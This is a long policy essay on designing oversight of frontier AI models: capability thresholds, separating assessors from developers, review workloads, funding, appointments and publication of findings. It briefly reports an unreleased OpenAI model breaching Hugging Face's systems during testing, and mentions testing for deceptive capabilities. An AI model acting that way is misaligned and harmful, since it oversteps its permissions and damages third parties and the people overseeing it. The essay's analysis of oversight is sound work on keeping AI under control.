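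Capability thresholds have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's definition of Critical describes what a model can do, but not how sure the company must be that the model can do it. In early August, OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra qualified, which is similar to using the upper end of an interval. Anthropic had doubts about Mythos 5 but treated it as below the higher biology threshold. The two companies' rules may differ a lot in practice even if they look equally strict as written.

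### Changing a threshold

One objection to fixing thresholds in advance is that AI changes too fast, so a developer that keeps strictly to an old framework could focus on the wrong danger. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the dangers the framework described. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document still dated from 2023 when the company was rewriting it in August 2026. By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, so models had become dangerous during testing as well as after release.

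This is a good argument for revising thresholds, but not for leaving them undecided. A decider can date each version, schedule the next review and publish the reasons for every change. When the NRC reduced the area for its cancer objective from 50 miles around a plant to 10, it explained that most of the significant exposure would occur within 10 miles. The change also made the objective harder to meet, because people close to a plant face a higher average risk than people across the larger area.

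Publishing the reasons for a change lets critics respond to them, though it doesn't make the change right. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but they found no clear justification for several of the changes by Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic's change may still have been the most consequential of them, but xAI's critics are left to guess whether the company learned something or just wanted more freedom.

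When a decider changes a threshold matters as much as why. A sensible rule would let the decider tighten a threshold at any time, but loosen it only for models that nobody has started to test. If a model exceeds a limit that now looks too strict, the decider could still release it, but would have to acknowledge that the model exceeds the limit. The rule would exempt changes made by people who don't know whom the changes will help. For example, the researchers in the trial with 153 novices lowered one standard before learning which novices had used AI.

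The clearest sign of failure is a developer moving a threshold after a result, just far enough to let the model through. Eleven days after its first finding on Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework, which looks bad. But it then applied the existing threshold and declared that Astra had met it, so this was not that failure. The test will be whether a model like Astra still counts as Critical under the new wording and, if it doesn't, whether OpenAI explains why.

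Other signs are easier to miss. Exceptions to the defaults may all favour release, or the decider may specify the statistic only after the estimate has been made. A threshold can also become so vague that no result would clearly cross it. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" progress in AI research, but Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". When METR estimates that AI has sped up a developer's research by a factor of 1.9, readers can tell that this is just short of double, but not whether it is substantial.

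## Choosing how far to separate when evidence is thin

Even with thresholds and defaults fixed in advance, someone has to interpret the results, and the designers of an assessment body have to decide how separate that person should be from whoever makes the decision. The record of earlier regulators does not settle this, so designers have to rely heavily on argument. There are serious arguments for both separation and integration, and both start from the shortage of data.

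### The argument for a separate organisation

The argument for institutional separation has three premises:

1. People with a stake in a decision tend to read the evidence in a way that suits them, often without noticing.
2. The scarcer the data, the more an assessment depends on judgement.
3. A separate organisation has no stake in the decision.

If all three are true, a separate organisation should assess frontier models, because data about their dangers are very scarce.

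There is evidence that having a stake in a decision distorts judgement, though most of it comes from outside AI. British officials who wanted to protect beef sales softened their advisers' draft on BSE. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The loss of trust doesn't prove that fees distorted any particular rating, but we would expect it if they had. The AI cases are harder to interpret. OpenAI declared that its own model had reached the Critical threshold, to its own considerable disadvantage, while Anthropic judged that its model fell short of a threshold that an informed critic thought it had crossed. Either company may simply have reported what it believed.

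An estimate depends more on the assessor's judgement when data are scarce. Suppose two assessors want to know what share of novices can complete a dangerous task with a model's help. One expects 5% and the other 20%, and each holds that view as firmly as if they had already watched 20 novices try. They then run a trial in which a tenth of the participants succeed. After 10 participants, the standard Bayesian calculation gives the first assessor an estimate of (1 + 1) / (20 + 10), or 6.7%, and the second (4 + 1) / (20 + 10), or 16.7%. After 500 participants, their estimates are 9.8% and 10.4%.

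The calculation assumes that both assessors accept the same trial. But an assessor with a stake in the result can choose easy tests or give up early, and so reach the wrong conclusion even with plenty of data.

A separate organisation can still have a stake in the result, which is the weak point in the case for separation. The rating agencies were separate companies, but the interests of the people who paid them still influenced them. Nguyen and colleagues report that outside evaluators of AI models mostly get access one release at a time, at the company's discretion and under a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding may therefore not get access to the next model. Some evaluators also hope to work for a developer one day. Separation improves the assessment only if the evaluator's stakes are smaller than the decision-maker's or bias it in a different direction.

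### The argument for keeping the jobs together

The argument for integration also has three premises:

1. When data are scarce, assessors and deciders have to go back and forth, because the assessors cannot study every option and the deciders cannot interpret the results alone.
2. Few people can do this work, so dividing them between two organisations weakens both.
3. A separate organisation answers more slowly, and may answer a different question from the one the decider is facing.

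Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon illustrates the back and forth between risk assessment and release decisions. On 28 October 2026, Google gave the model only to selected cyber defenders. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company planned to gather feedback and adjust the guardrails before a wider release. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release 13 days later in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Under a plan like this, each change to the guardrails alters the remaining risk, so someone has to estimate it again before the next decision. But people in different organisations can also go back and forth if they have access and a reason to talk. The need for exchange is therefore an argument against an assessor who works apart from the decision-makers and only reports at the end, but it doesn't show that assessment and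 decision-making belong in one unit.

The shortage of experts is the best-supported premise on either side. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Companies and other private owners also hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. ABC News calls the US government's assessment centre "tiny".

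It is less clear that this shortage favours integration. Merging a government's assessors with its regulators would not bring in anybody from the companies. And if a country has only 50 good evaluators, it may do better to keep them together in a body separate from the regulators than to give a few to each regulator that deals with AI. The Tony Blair Institute's position paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) suggests that the AI Safety Institute's tools and information could serve regulators in many sectors.

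The American workplace agencies suffered from slow answers to the wrong questions, partly because the assessor chose its own topics. A clear mandate and a deadline would help. The Federation of American Scientists admits that putting an assessor between AI developers and the deciding agencies would take time and money. It expects both to be manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. This is plausible, though nobody has tried it with frontier models on a commercial schedule.

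Assessors sometimes need to ask questions that the decider has not asked, because an assessor who only answers the decider's questions will not find the dangers the decider has overlooked. Hatheway complains that the US centre largely studies national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wants independent researchers to look at privacy and the integrity of information as well.

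### Who has the larger conflict of interest?

These arguments differ in strength for developers and public authorities. A developer usually has a direct interest in releasing a model, because it earns money from the release while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. But fear of lawsuits and scandal can weigh against release, and some companies may have reason to overstate a danger because a reputation for building alarmingly powerful models can be good for business.

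A public authority has a political interest, which can favour either leniency or caution. The order that set up the American testing process opens by declaring that the government will "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An assessor who works for that government might hesitate to report a reason for regulating. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks pushed the same administration into improvised regulation twice in one summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials also have a reason to be cautious, because they know that the public will blame them for an attack they failed to prevent, while hardly anybody will notice the benefits of a model they delayed.

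On balance, the case for separating risk assessment from the developer is stronger than the case for separating it from elected politicians. The developer's stake is larger and more constant, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Politicians are supposed to influence how much risk a country accepts, although they should not influence the estimate of that risk.

One reasonable objection is that readers who know a company wants to release its model can discount its reassurances, but would find it much harder to discount the findings of a public assessor whose superiors wanted leniency in May and caution in July. However, discounting only works if readers have some idea how large the bias is. A company that holds all the data can keep them from finding out, while an outside assessor with access can rerun the tests.

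The direction of the developer's bias also shows where to send a small number of outside assessors. When a company announces that its own model has crossed a threshold, it is speaking against its interest, so there is usually little need to check. The assessors should concentrate on models that a company places just below a threshold, such as those that Anthropic judged to fall short of CB-2.

Separating assessment from the developer also loses more expertise, since the experts work there. This is a reason to add an outside assessor and keep the internal one. The company's own team can test a model throughout its development, and the outsiders can check the team's work. Axios reports that the leaders of three main companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, now want outsiders to examine frontier models before public release. Their agreement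 makes the arrangement easier to set up, although large companies can also bear the burden of testing more easily than small rivals.

For a public authority, functional separation and a published assessment will often be enough, and they let a government keep its few experts in one organisation. But this arrangement depends mainly on publication, which is not possible when the assessment is secret, as with the NSA's classified tests of cyber capabilities. Even the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The large companies had read it, but open-source developers were largely left out, as Stan (2026) describes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Where outsiders cannot read an assessment, someone who has a security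 clearance and does not work for the assessors' employer should check it.

### Should the assessor have power over the developer?

An outside assessor can also be a regulator, as the EU AI Office is. The Tony Blair Institute argued against combining the two roles in Britain. It proposed a law making the AI Safety Institute an independent technical body that would advance the science of testing, advise the government and report publicly on whether companies kept their safety commitments. Existing regulators, or eventually a new one, would punish companies that broke their commitments. Oversight of British health data is already split this way, with the National Data Guardian issuing guidance and the Information Commissioner's Office holding the enforcement powers.

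The paper's main reason was that the power to punish would damage the institute's good working relationship with the companies, on which it depends. This is reasonable when access is voluntary, because a company is more likely to show an unreleased model to an assessor that cannot punish it. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. These companies had an obvious interest in an assessor that could not fine them.

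A comparison from early 2025 gives the paper only weak support. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Looking Ahead* that the British institute had evaluated 16 models, while the EU AI Office, which can investigate breaches of the law, had not yet evaluated any. But the EU office was still looking for its lead scientific adviser and had been busy running a consultation on its code of practice with more than 1,000 participants, and these facts explain the difference better than its legal powers do.

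Hatheway takes the opposing view, that "reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". She was writing in May 2026 about American plans for government review, and the order that followed in June fits her description. It provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Even if a model showed alarming capabilities in the NSA's tests, the order itself would not give anyone the power to stop its release.

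The two views can be reconciled, because a finding needs consequences but someone other than the assessor can impose them. Hatheway wants universities and nonprofits to run independent testing laboratories, which would publish their results and would have no power to punish anyone either. The British paper also called for penalties, and suggested that ministers could impose them based on the institute's evidence until a regulator was ready, with safeguards against politicisation. Leaving penalties to someone else spares the assessor some of the pressure that the French pesticide agency faced once it had the power to decide.

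The British proposal is weakest on timing. It would have let the technical body start work and postponed the long-term question of enforcement. More than two years later, developers in Britain still decide for themselves whether to release a model. A government that wants a non-regulatory assessor should name the body that must act on its findings when it creates the assessor. Otherwise, the temporary arrangement is likely to become permanent.

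### Four arrangements compared

The table applies these arguments to AI. Its entries are judgements, some of them based on only one or two cases from other fields.

| Arrangement | Speed | Expertise | Exposure to pressure | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Fastest, because the same people can test again whenever the options change | Uses scarce experts once | Highest, since a preference can shape the estimate before anyone else sees it | One unit answers for everything, but outsiders struggle to tell findings from preferences |
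| Functional separation inside one organisation | Nearly as fast if the two units talk | Shares one pool of experts, though a small team may be too small to divide | Assessors and deciders still have the same boss | Good if the organisation publishes the assessment and the decision separately |
| Institutional separation, with an outside body | Slower, unless it has deadlines and knows which options are open | Has to recruit its own experts, and the decider still needs some | Safe from the decider's orders, but exposed to whoever controls its money and access | Clear about who found what, although each body can blame the other |
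| Independent review panel, added to any of the above | Adds days or weeks | Borrows experts part-time, some of whom may have ties to developers | Members have less to lose, but depend on what the assessor shows them | Good if the panel publishes its review, and the decider stays responsible |

For a developer, the table supports functional separation inside the company, with an outside body to check models near a threshold. A part-time panel is a poor substitute for the outside body because the developer's own staff would still choose the tests and supply the data. For a public authority with only a few dozen experts, functional separation with a review panel is a better start than a new agency.

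A government should separate assessment further from decisions if its politicians start pressuring the assessors. The American centre shows some warning signs. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that the centre's head left in July 2026 after three months, with no public explanation. Officials later asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. But a new agency would need a budget and a leader that the same politicians could not easily change, or they would pressure that agency instead.

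### Thirty days at Google's pace

How much a slow assessor matters depends on how often developers release models. Google DeepMind released four in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would review such models for up to 30 days before release (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). The American order also allows up to 30 days, and that period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners.

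The average number of models under review equals the release rate multiplied by the length of each review. Four releases in 49 days, with a 30-day review for each, give an average of 4/49 × 30, or about 2.4. This may be slightly too high, because four releases have only three gaps between them. Using three instead of four gives about 1.8.

The actual dates give a similar picture.

| Model | First release | Start of a 30-day review |
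|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | About 30 September | 31 August |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October, to cyber defenders | 28 September |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 19 October |

Argon's date comes from counting back seven weeks from Neon. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a page in a software directory, puts Argon two weeks before Carbon. Using that date would not change the peak. Hydrogen's date comes from Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026).

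Assessors would have been reviewing three Google models at once from 19 to 28 October. If the review of Carbon had instead lasted until its general release on 10 November, the three reviews would have overlapped for 22 days. The rules therefore need to specify which release ends the review.

A longer review would be much harder to staff. The draft order allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). At Google's autumn pace, about seven of its models would be under review at once with a 90-day review, and about one with a 14-day review. That pace can change quickly. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes an earlier run of smaller models, and at that rate only about one would have been under review at a time with a 30-day review.

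On 5 November, 30-day reviews would have been under way for five models from three companies: Google's Hydrogen and Neon, the Anthropic model that became Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough review takes ten people working full time for 30 days. Google's models alone would need about 24 people on average and 30 at the peak, and the five models of early November would need 50. An assessor with 20 people could assign only four to each of those five. Because the review has a deadline, the assessors would run fewer tests and make fewer attempts to get round the safeguards rather than delay any reviews, and the final report might look much the same.

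### Assessing continuously

Assessors could save effort by reviewing some releases less thoroughly, but they can't identify the harmless ones from price or overall score. Google sold Hydrogen as a cheaper model, yet it was said to outscore the earlier Argon, according to the title of Riley (2026), *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon*. Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, but one version of it beat Carbon by five points on a test of visual reasoning. A model could make a similar jump in a dangerous skill while its overall score barely changed.

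Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring it continuously, because a certificate for one model on one date soon goes out of date. In practice, a standing team might work like this:

1. It assesses the developer's most capable model in full every quarter, including models the developer has not released.
2. Before each release, it runs a short check on every dangerous capability.
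3. It compares the results with the last model that it assessed in full. Comparing them with the previous release would let many small increases add up unnoticed.
4. If any capability has risen by more than a margin fixed in advance, the release waits for a full assessment.
5. After release, the team keeps watching for misuse and for changes to the safeguards.

Suppose the short check takes five people one week, and three people monitor the developer permanently. At Google's autumn pace, the team would need about nine people on average, compared with 24 for a full assessment of every release. If half the releases triggered a full assessment, it would need about 18. Most of the saving therefore depends on the short check being good enough to clear most models. Assessors would have to test this by occasionally giving a full assessment to a model that had passed.

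The tests also need updating, and Hassabis suggests doing this perhaps quarterly to start with. At its autumn pace, Google would release about seven models between updates, and by the seventh, its developers would have had plenty of time to learn how to score well on the tests. Hassabis also wants the standards body eventually to write tests that the developers have not seen.

Continuous assessment suits models that are dangerous before release, like the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face during testing. It also weakens the complaint that outside assessors are slow, since a team with a recent estimate can check a new model in a week. But a permanent team comes to depend on the developer's cooperation and may grow friendly with the people it is checking, which is also a concern with embedded assessment. Certifying the process may also replace judging the model. A company can follow an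 excellent procedure and still build something it should not release, so the decider needs a current estimate for that model before each release.

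## Funding, appointing and empowering the assessors

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled the standards body he proposed in July 2026 on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which licenses American stockbrokers, writes and enforces rules for them, and monitors the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

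The AI version would work as follows:

- The industry would pay for it.
- During the review of up to 30 days before each release, testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.
- Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved itself, it would become a condition of deploying a model in the US.
- If the tests revealed a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

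Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials before he published the plan. He told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

### What became of the plan

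The government's version stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 for a Chinese financial news site, relays a report that the White House had drafted an executive order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

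By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it at the end of the year or early in 2027, "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

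On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the accord asks of each company:

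1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

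The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*) has since agreed deadlines with the companies. The companies are to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, then form the board committees and write standards for the internal controls by 31 January 2027. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the "key areas" the controls should monitor are not yet fully defined.

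The order of these deadlines is odd. The companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for agreeing on what the auditors should check, and possibly before SAFA exists to accredit them. The auditors' job is also narrower than risk assessment. They will judge whether a company's controls work, which leaves the company to estimate how dangerous its model is.

### A basis in law

Three public bodies already assess frontier models, and their legal positions differ widely.

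| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers created it in 2023 without a statute | The Commerce Department created it in 2023 without a statute | The AI Act gives powers to the European Commission, which acts through the Office |
| Money | A government department's budget | A government department's budget | The EU budget |
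| Leaders | Government appointees | Government appointees | Commission officials |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | The Commission can demand it, including source code |
| Power over developers | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

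A statute protects an assessor because neither a company nor a minister can end its work by changing their mind. American law protects FINRA this way by requiring nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, so a broker who dislikes its findings cannot simply leave. Hassabis's body would start without the power to require participation, and SAFA may never acquire it. Without it, the developers with the most to hide could stay out, leaving the responsible ones to bear the delay and expense alone.

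Hassabis's answer is to make participation compulsory later, which is sensible if someone other than the participants decides when. The collapse of the White House plan suggests how hard that step could be, since two companies' objections were enough to stall even a draft. In June, when Trump signed his order on testing frontier models, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Three months later, having first tried to work through government, OpenAI was helping to plan a body that no government would oversee.

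The law can also require audits, as Illinois' SB 315 does, whereas audits under the White House accord rest on a promise. A developer can abandon a promise when an audit becomes inconvenient, but it would need a legislature to change the law to escape a legal duty. However, a legal duty does little good if the developer can pick a friendly auditor, set the scope and keep the report to itself. Anyone judging an audit law should therefore check its rules on auditor selection, scope and disclosure before its penalties.

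The drawback of legislation is that it is slow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
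| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed. At the pace of releases in autumn 2026, Google alone would release more than 40 models in that time. The bill partly deals with this delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. A legislature could similarly give assessors a right of access at once and set the detailed standards later.

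### Whose money

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy replied to Hassabis that industry funding is acceptable for only some of the work. Nguyen used to be the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi held a similar post at NIST, the standards agency that includes the American centre. They would divide the work between three kinds of institution.

| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
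|---|---|---|
| Write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested" | A standards body | Neutral sources only, with no money from AI companies |
| Build and maintain shared test equipment and software | An engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks | AI companies |
| Evaluate the models | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Largely open, though companies would make commitments lasting several years |

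The plan is right to apply its strictest rule to the definition of "safe", because a company that influences the definition benefits in every evaluation that uses it, rather than just one.

The plan is weaker on test infrastructure, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as neutral engineering. Whoever builds the testing software decides how many attempts a model gets and which tools it can use. The standards body should specify these settings, even if companies pay for the programming. Dividing the work also requires three organisations to coordinate their updates. If the specifications change in March and the software in June, evaluators will spend the spring testing against outdated rules.

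Nguyen and colleagues want one agreement to cover both the evaluators' funding and their access, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover unreleased models that the company uses internally. A company could still refuse to renew, so the length of the agreement and the number of companies paying both matter.

Suppose an assessor costs $60 million a year and three companies share the bill equally. If one leaves, the assessor loses a third of its income. Without a reserve, it has to dismiss staff within months, and its director will think about that before publishing anything that might drive a company away. A $60 million reserve would cover the gap for three years. A compulsory levy would be even safer, because a company that resented the assessor would still have to pay.

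Public funding shifts leverage from the companies to politicians, as happened with IRIS, the American toxicity programme. Public salaries also make it harder to compete with AI companies for staff. A levy that the legislature sets for several years at a time, and that the assessor collects directly, seems the best compromise. The legislature would have less control over spending, which matters if the assessor turns out to be wasteful.

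### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Nguyen and colleagues call credit ratings the closest analogy to companies funding their own evaluators. A bank that wants to sell bonds pays an agency to rate them, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. The bank can ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous. An agency with strict standards therefore loses business to its rivals, even if no analyst deliberately inflates a rating.

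That mechanism needs competition, and Hassabis's body would have no competitors. Once membership became compulsory, a developer could not take its model to a more lenient tester. The comparison fits the White House accord much better, because each company in the accord hires its own auditor. An auditor who reports that OpenAI's controls are failing may lose OpenAI's business, and the other five signatories will notice.

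The comparison with rating agencies understates the difficulty of AI assessment in two other ways. Rating agencies had many clients, although a few banks supplied much of the business in mortgage bonds, while an AI assessor might have only three. Bonds also default often enough that investors can eventually check the ratings against what happened. If nobody uses an AI model to make a weapon in its first year, the assessor may have been right that the model was harmless, or the safeguards may have worked, or nobody competent may have tried. An AI assessor could therefore be too lenient for years without anyone being able to tell.

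The obvious remedy for the accord's auditors is to have companies pay into a common pool and let a public authority assign and rotate the auditors. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar system for complex bonds, but the final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. A newly assigned auditor who knows nothing about a company's systems needs months to become useful, but terms of about three years would limit how often this happens.

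A different danger for a single body is that the industry gradually gains control of its board. FINRA guards against this by having more public governors than industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues report a lingering worry about "composition drift", in which the public members develop interests of their own and the board stops putting the public first.

### Appointing and removing leaders

According to 李, SAFA's working group was considering candidates for chief executive and chair who included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and former White House advisers from both parties. It had not approached all of them. The candidates are well respected, but three companies that SAFA would oversee were helping to choose them. A chair who owes the job to those companies may still feel free to defy them, but it would be unwise to rely on that when designing an oversight body.

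Government appointment can leave a body without a permanent head, as at the American centre, and an acting head knows they are easy to replace.

Fixed terms help prevent a president from taking over a board if fewer than half the seats fall vacant during one presidency. On a board of seven members with seven-year terms, where one seat falls vacant each year, a president in office for four years can fill four seats, which is a majority. With nine members on nine-year terms, the same president can fill only four of the nine. Splitting the appointments between, say, the government, the legislature and a scientific academy makes a takeover harder still.

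Fixed terms protect assessors only if nobody can dismiss them early. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed a president to remove them only for cause. A private non-profit like FINRA is less exposed to such dismissals because its staff do not work for the president, which is one good argument for Hassabis's model. But this security also protects bad leaders. A board could reduce that risk by allowing removal for neglect or misconduct, with published reasons and a two-thirds vote.

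### Staff who have worked for developers, or hope to

Most people who can test a frontier model well have some connection with the companies that develop them, as do the reported candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which evaluates those companies' models. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the American centre. Both are obvious choices for their expertise. A rule excluding everyone with such ties would leave the job to someone who knew much less about it.

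The EU's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to be independent of every AI provider, take no instructions from anyone, and declare their interests publicly. These rules protect the panel's reputation, but they exclude anyone currently employed by a developer, including people who may be the only ones to have seen a particular kind of failure.

In the longer term, Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession, with scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that it stops being "a waystation to frontier company employment". They would still let companies lend engineers to build the shared test software. Treating the two roles differently seems right. The rules should be strictest for people who judge a model, and could bar them from holding shares in any developer or joining one for a year or two afterwards. An engineer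 on loan who maintains the servers only needs to stay out of the judging. A ban on later employment has to come with compensation, or good candidates will go straight to the companies.

### Who chooses what to assess

Under Hassabis's plan, an upcoming release triggers the review, so the body would miss models that a company uses only internally. It would also have to decide which developers to cover. SAFA's planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, but reserved the right to include them if their models became capable enough. But nobody can be sure how capable a model is before assessing it.

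The EU avoids this circularity by using a crude proxy. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. This test is easy to apply, but it will miss an unusually dangerous small model.

The scientific panel can catch some of these. Under Article 90 of the Act, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name the developer and give the facts and reasons for the suspicion. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

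This is a good arrangement for an organisation that both assesses and enforces. The Commission might prefer to overlook a model for political reasons, such as a trade dispute, and the panel gives people outside its chain of command a formal way to object. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. Requiring it to reply in writing within, say, 30 days would make the panel's power much stronger with little extra work.

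The British institute has less protection. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were entitled to do this, but Nguyen and colleagues expect people to distrust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protecting a budget for assessing effects on rights.

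Letting assessors choose all their own questions is no better, because regulators may have no use for the results, as happened with American workplace-safety research. An assessor could instead spend most of its time on the decider's questions and keep a fixed share, perhaps a fifth, for its own. With 40 staff, that is eight people, enough to investigate a danger that nobody has asked about, though the decider would get a fifth fewer reviews.

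### The power to publish

As Mascellino describes them, none of the accord's four layers requires anyone to publish an auditor's findings. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board. That helps directors who want to stay informed, but outsiders will learn only what the company tells them, and the government has no guarantee of learning more.

An assessor with a right to publish is harder to pressure in private. Officials who want a sentence removed have to argue for the removal before a known publication date, and the assessor can refuse. The assessor must have this right by default, because one who needs permission for each report will soon learn which kinds of reports are approved and may write them accordingly.

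Publishing a detailed account of how a model helped someone plan an attack could help the next attacker, and companies will be less candid if rivals can read about their systems. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies. They propose setting three tiers of disclosure before there are any findings: ratings for the public, detailed findings for the developer, and classified annexes for dangerous capabilities. A small group of intelligence officials could tell the testers about real threats, but would not write the tests.

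Setting the tiers early matters because, as they warn, national-security designations tend to expand when nobody has defined them. As a simple safeguard, the assessor could publish how many findings it withheld and under which heading. This would keep the findings secret but let readers notice if the number classified rose from two to thirty in the year that a government took a strong interest in AI exports.

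### Whether anyone can certify a model yet

A formal assessment body may be premature. Models quickly reach top scores on most benchmarks, testers often report results without their uncertainty, and a model can change a week after its test. Certifying models on such evidence could do harm, because customers and politicians would treat the certificate as proof of safety and relax. Nguyen and colleagues accept most of this, and agree that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They argue that the body should start anyway, state plainly that its early findings are provisional, and be required by its charter to revise its methods.

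The reply works only if "provisional" means something. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models submitted are dangerous, and that the tests catch 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. Then 3 dangerous models and 81 safe ones pass. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 3 in 84, or about 3.6%, which is useful to know but far from a guarantee of safety.

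When tests are immature, however, nobody knows whether they catch 70% of dangerous models. If they catch only 30%, a model that passes still has an 8% chance of being dangerous, and we have learned very little from the pass. If they catch 90%, the chance is 1.2%. An honest assessor would report that range as a provisional finding and state the assumption behind it. A badge marked "provisional" would leave out this information, and advertisers would probably drop the word.

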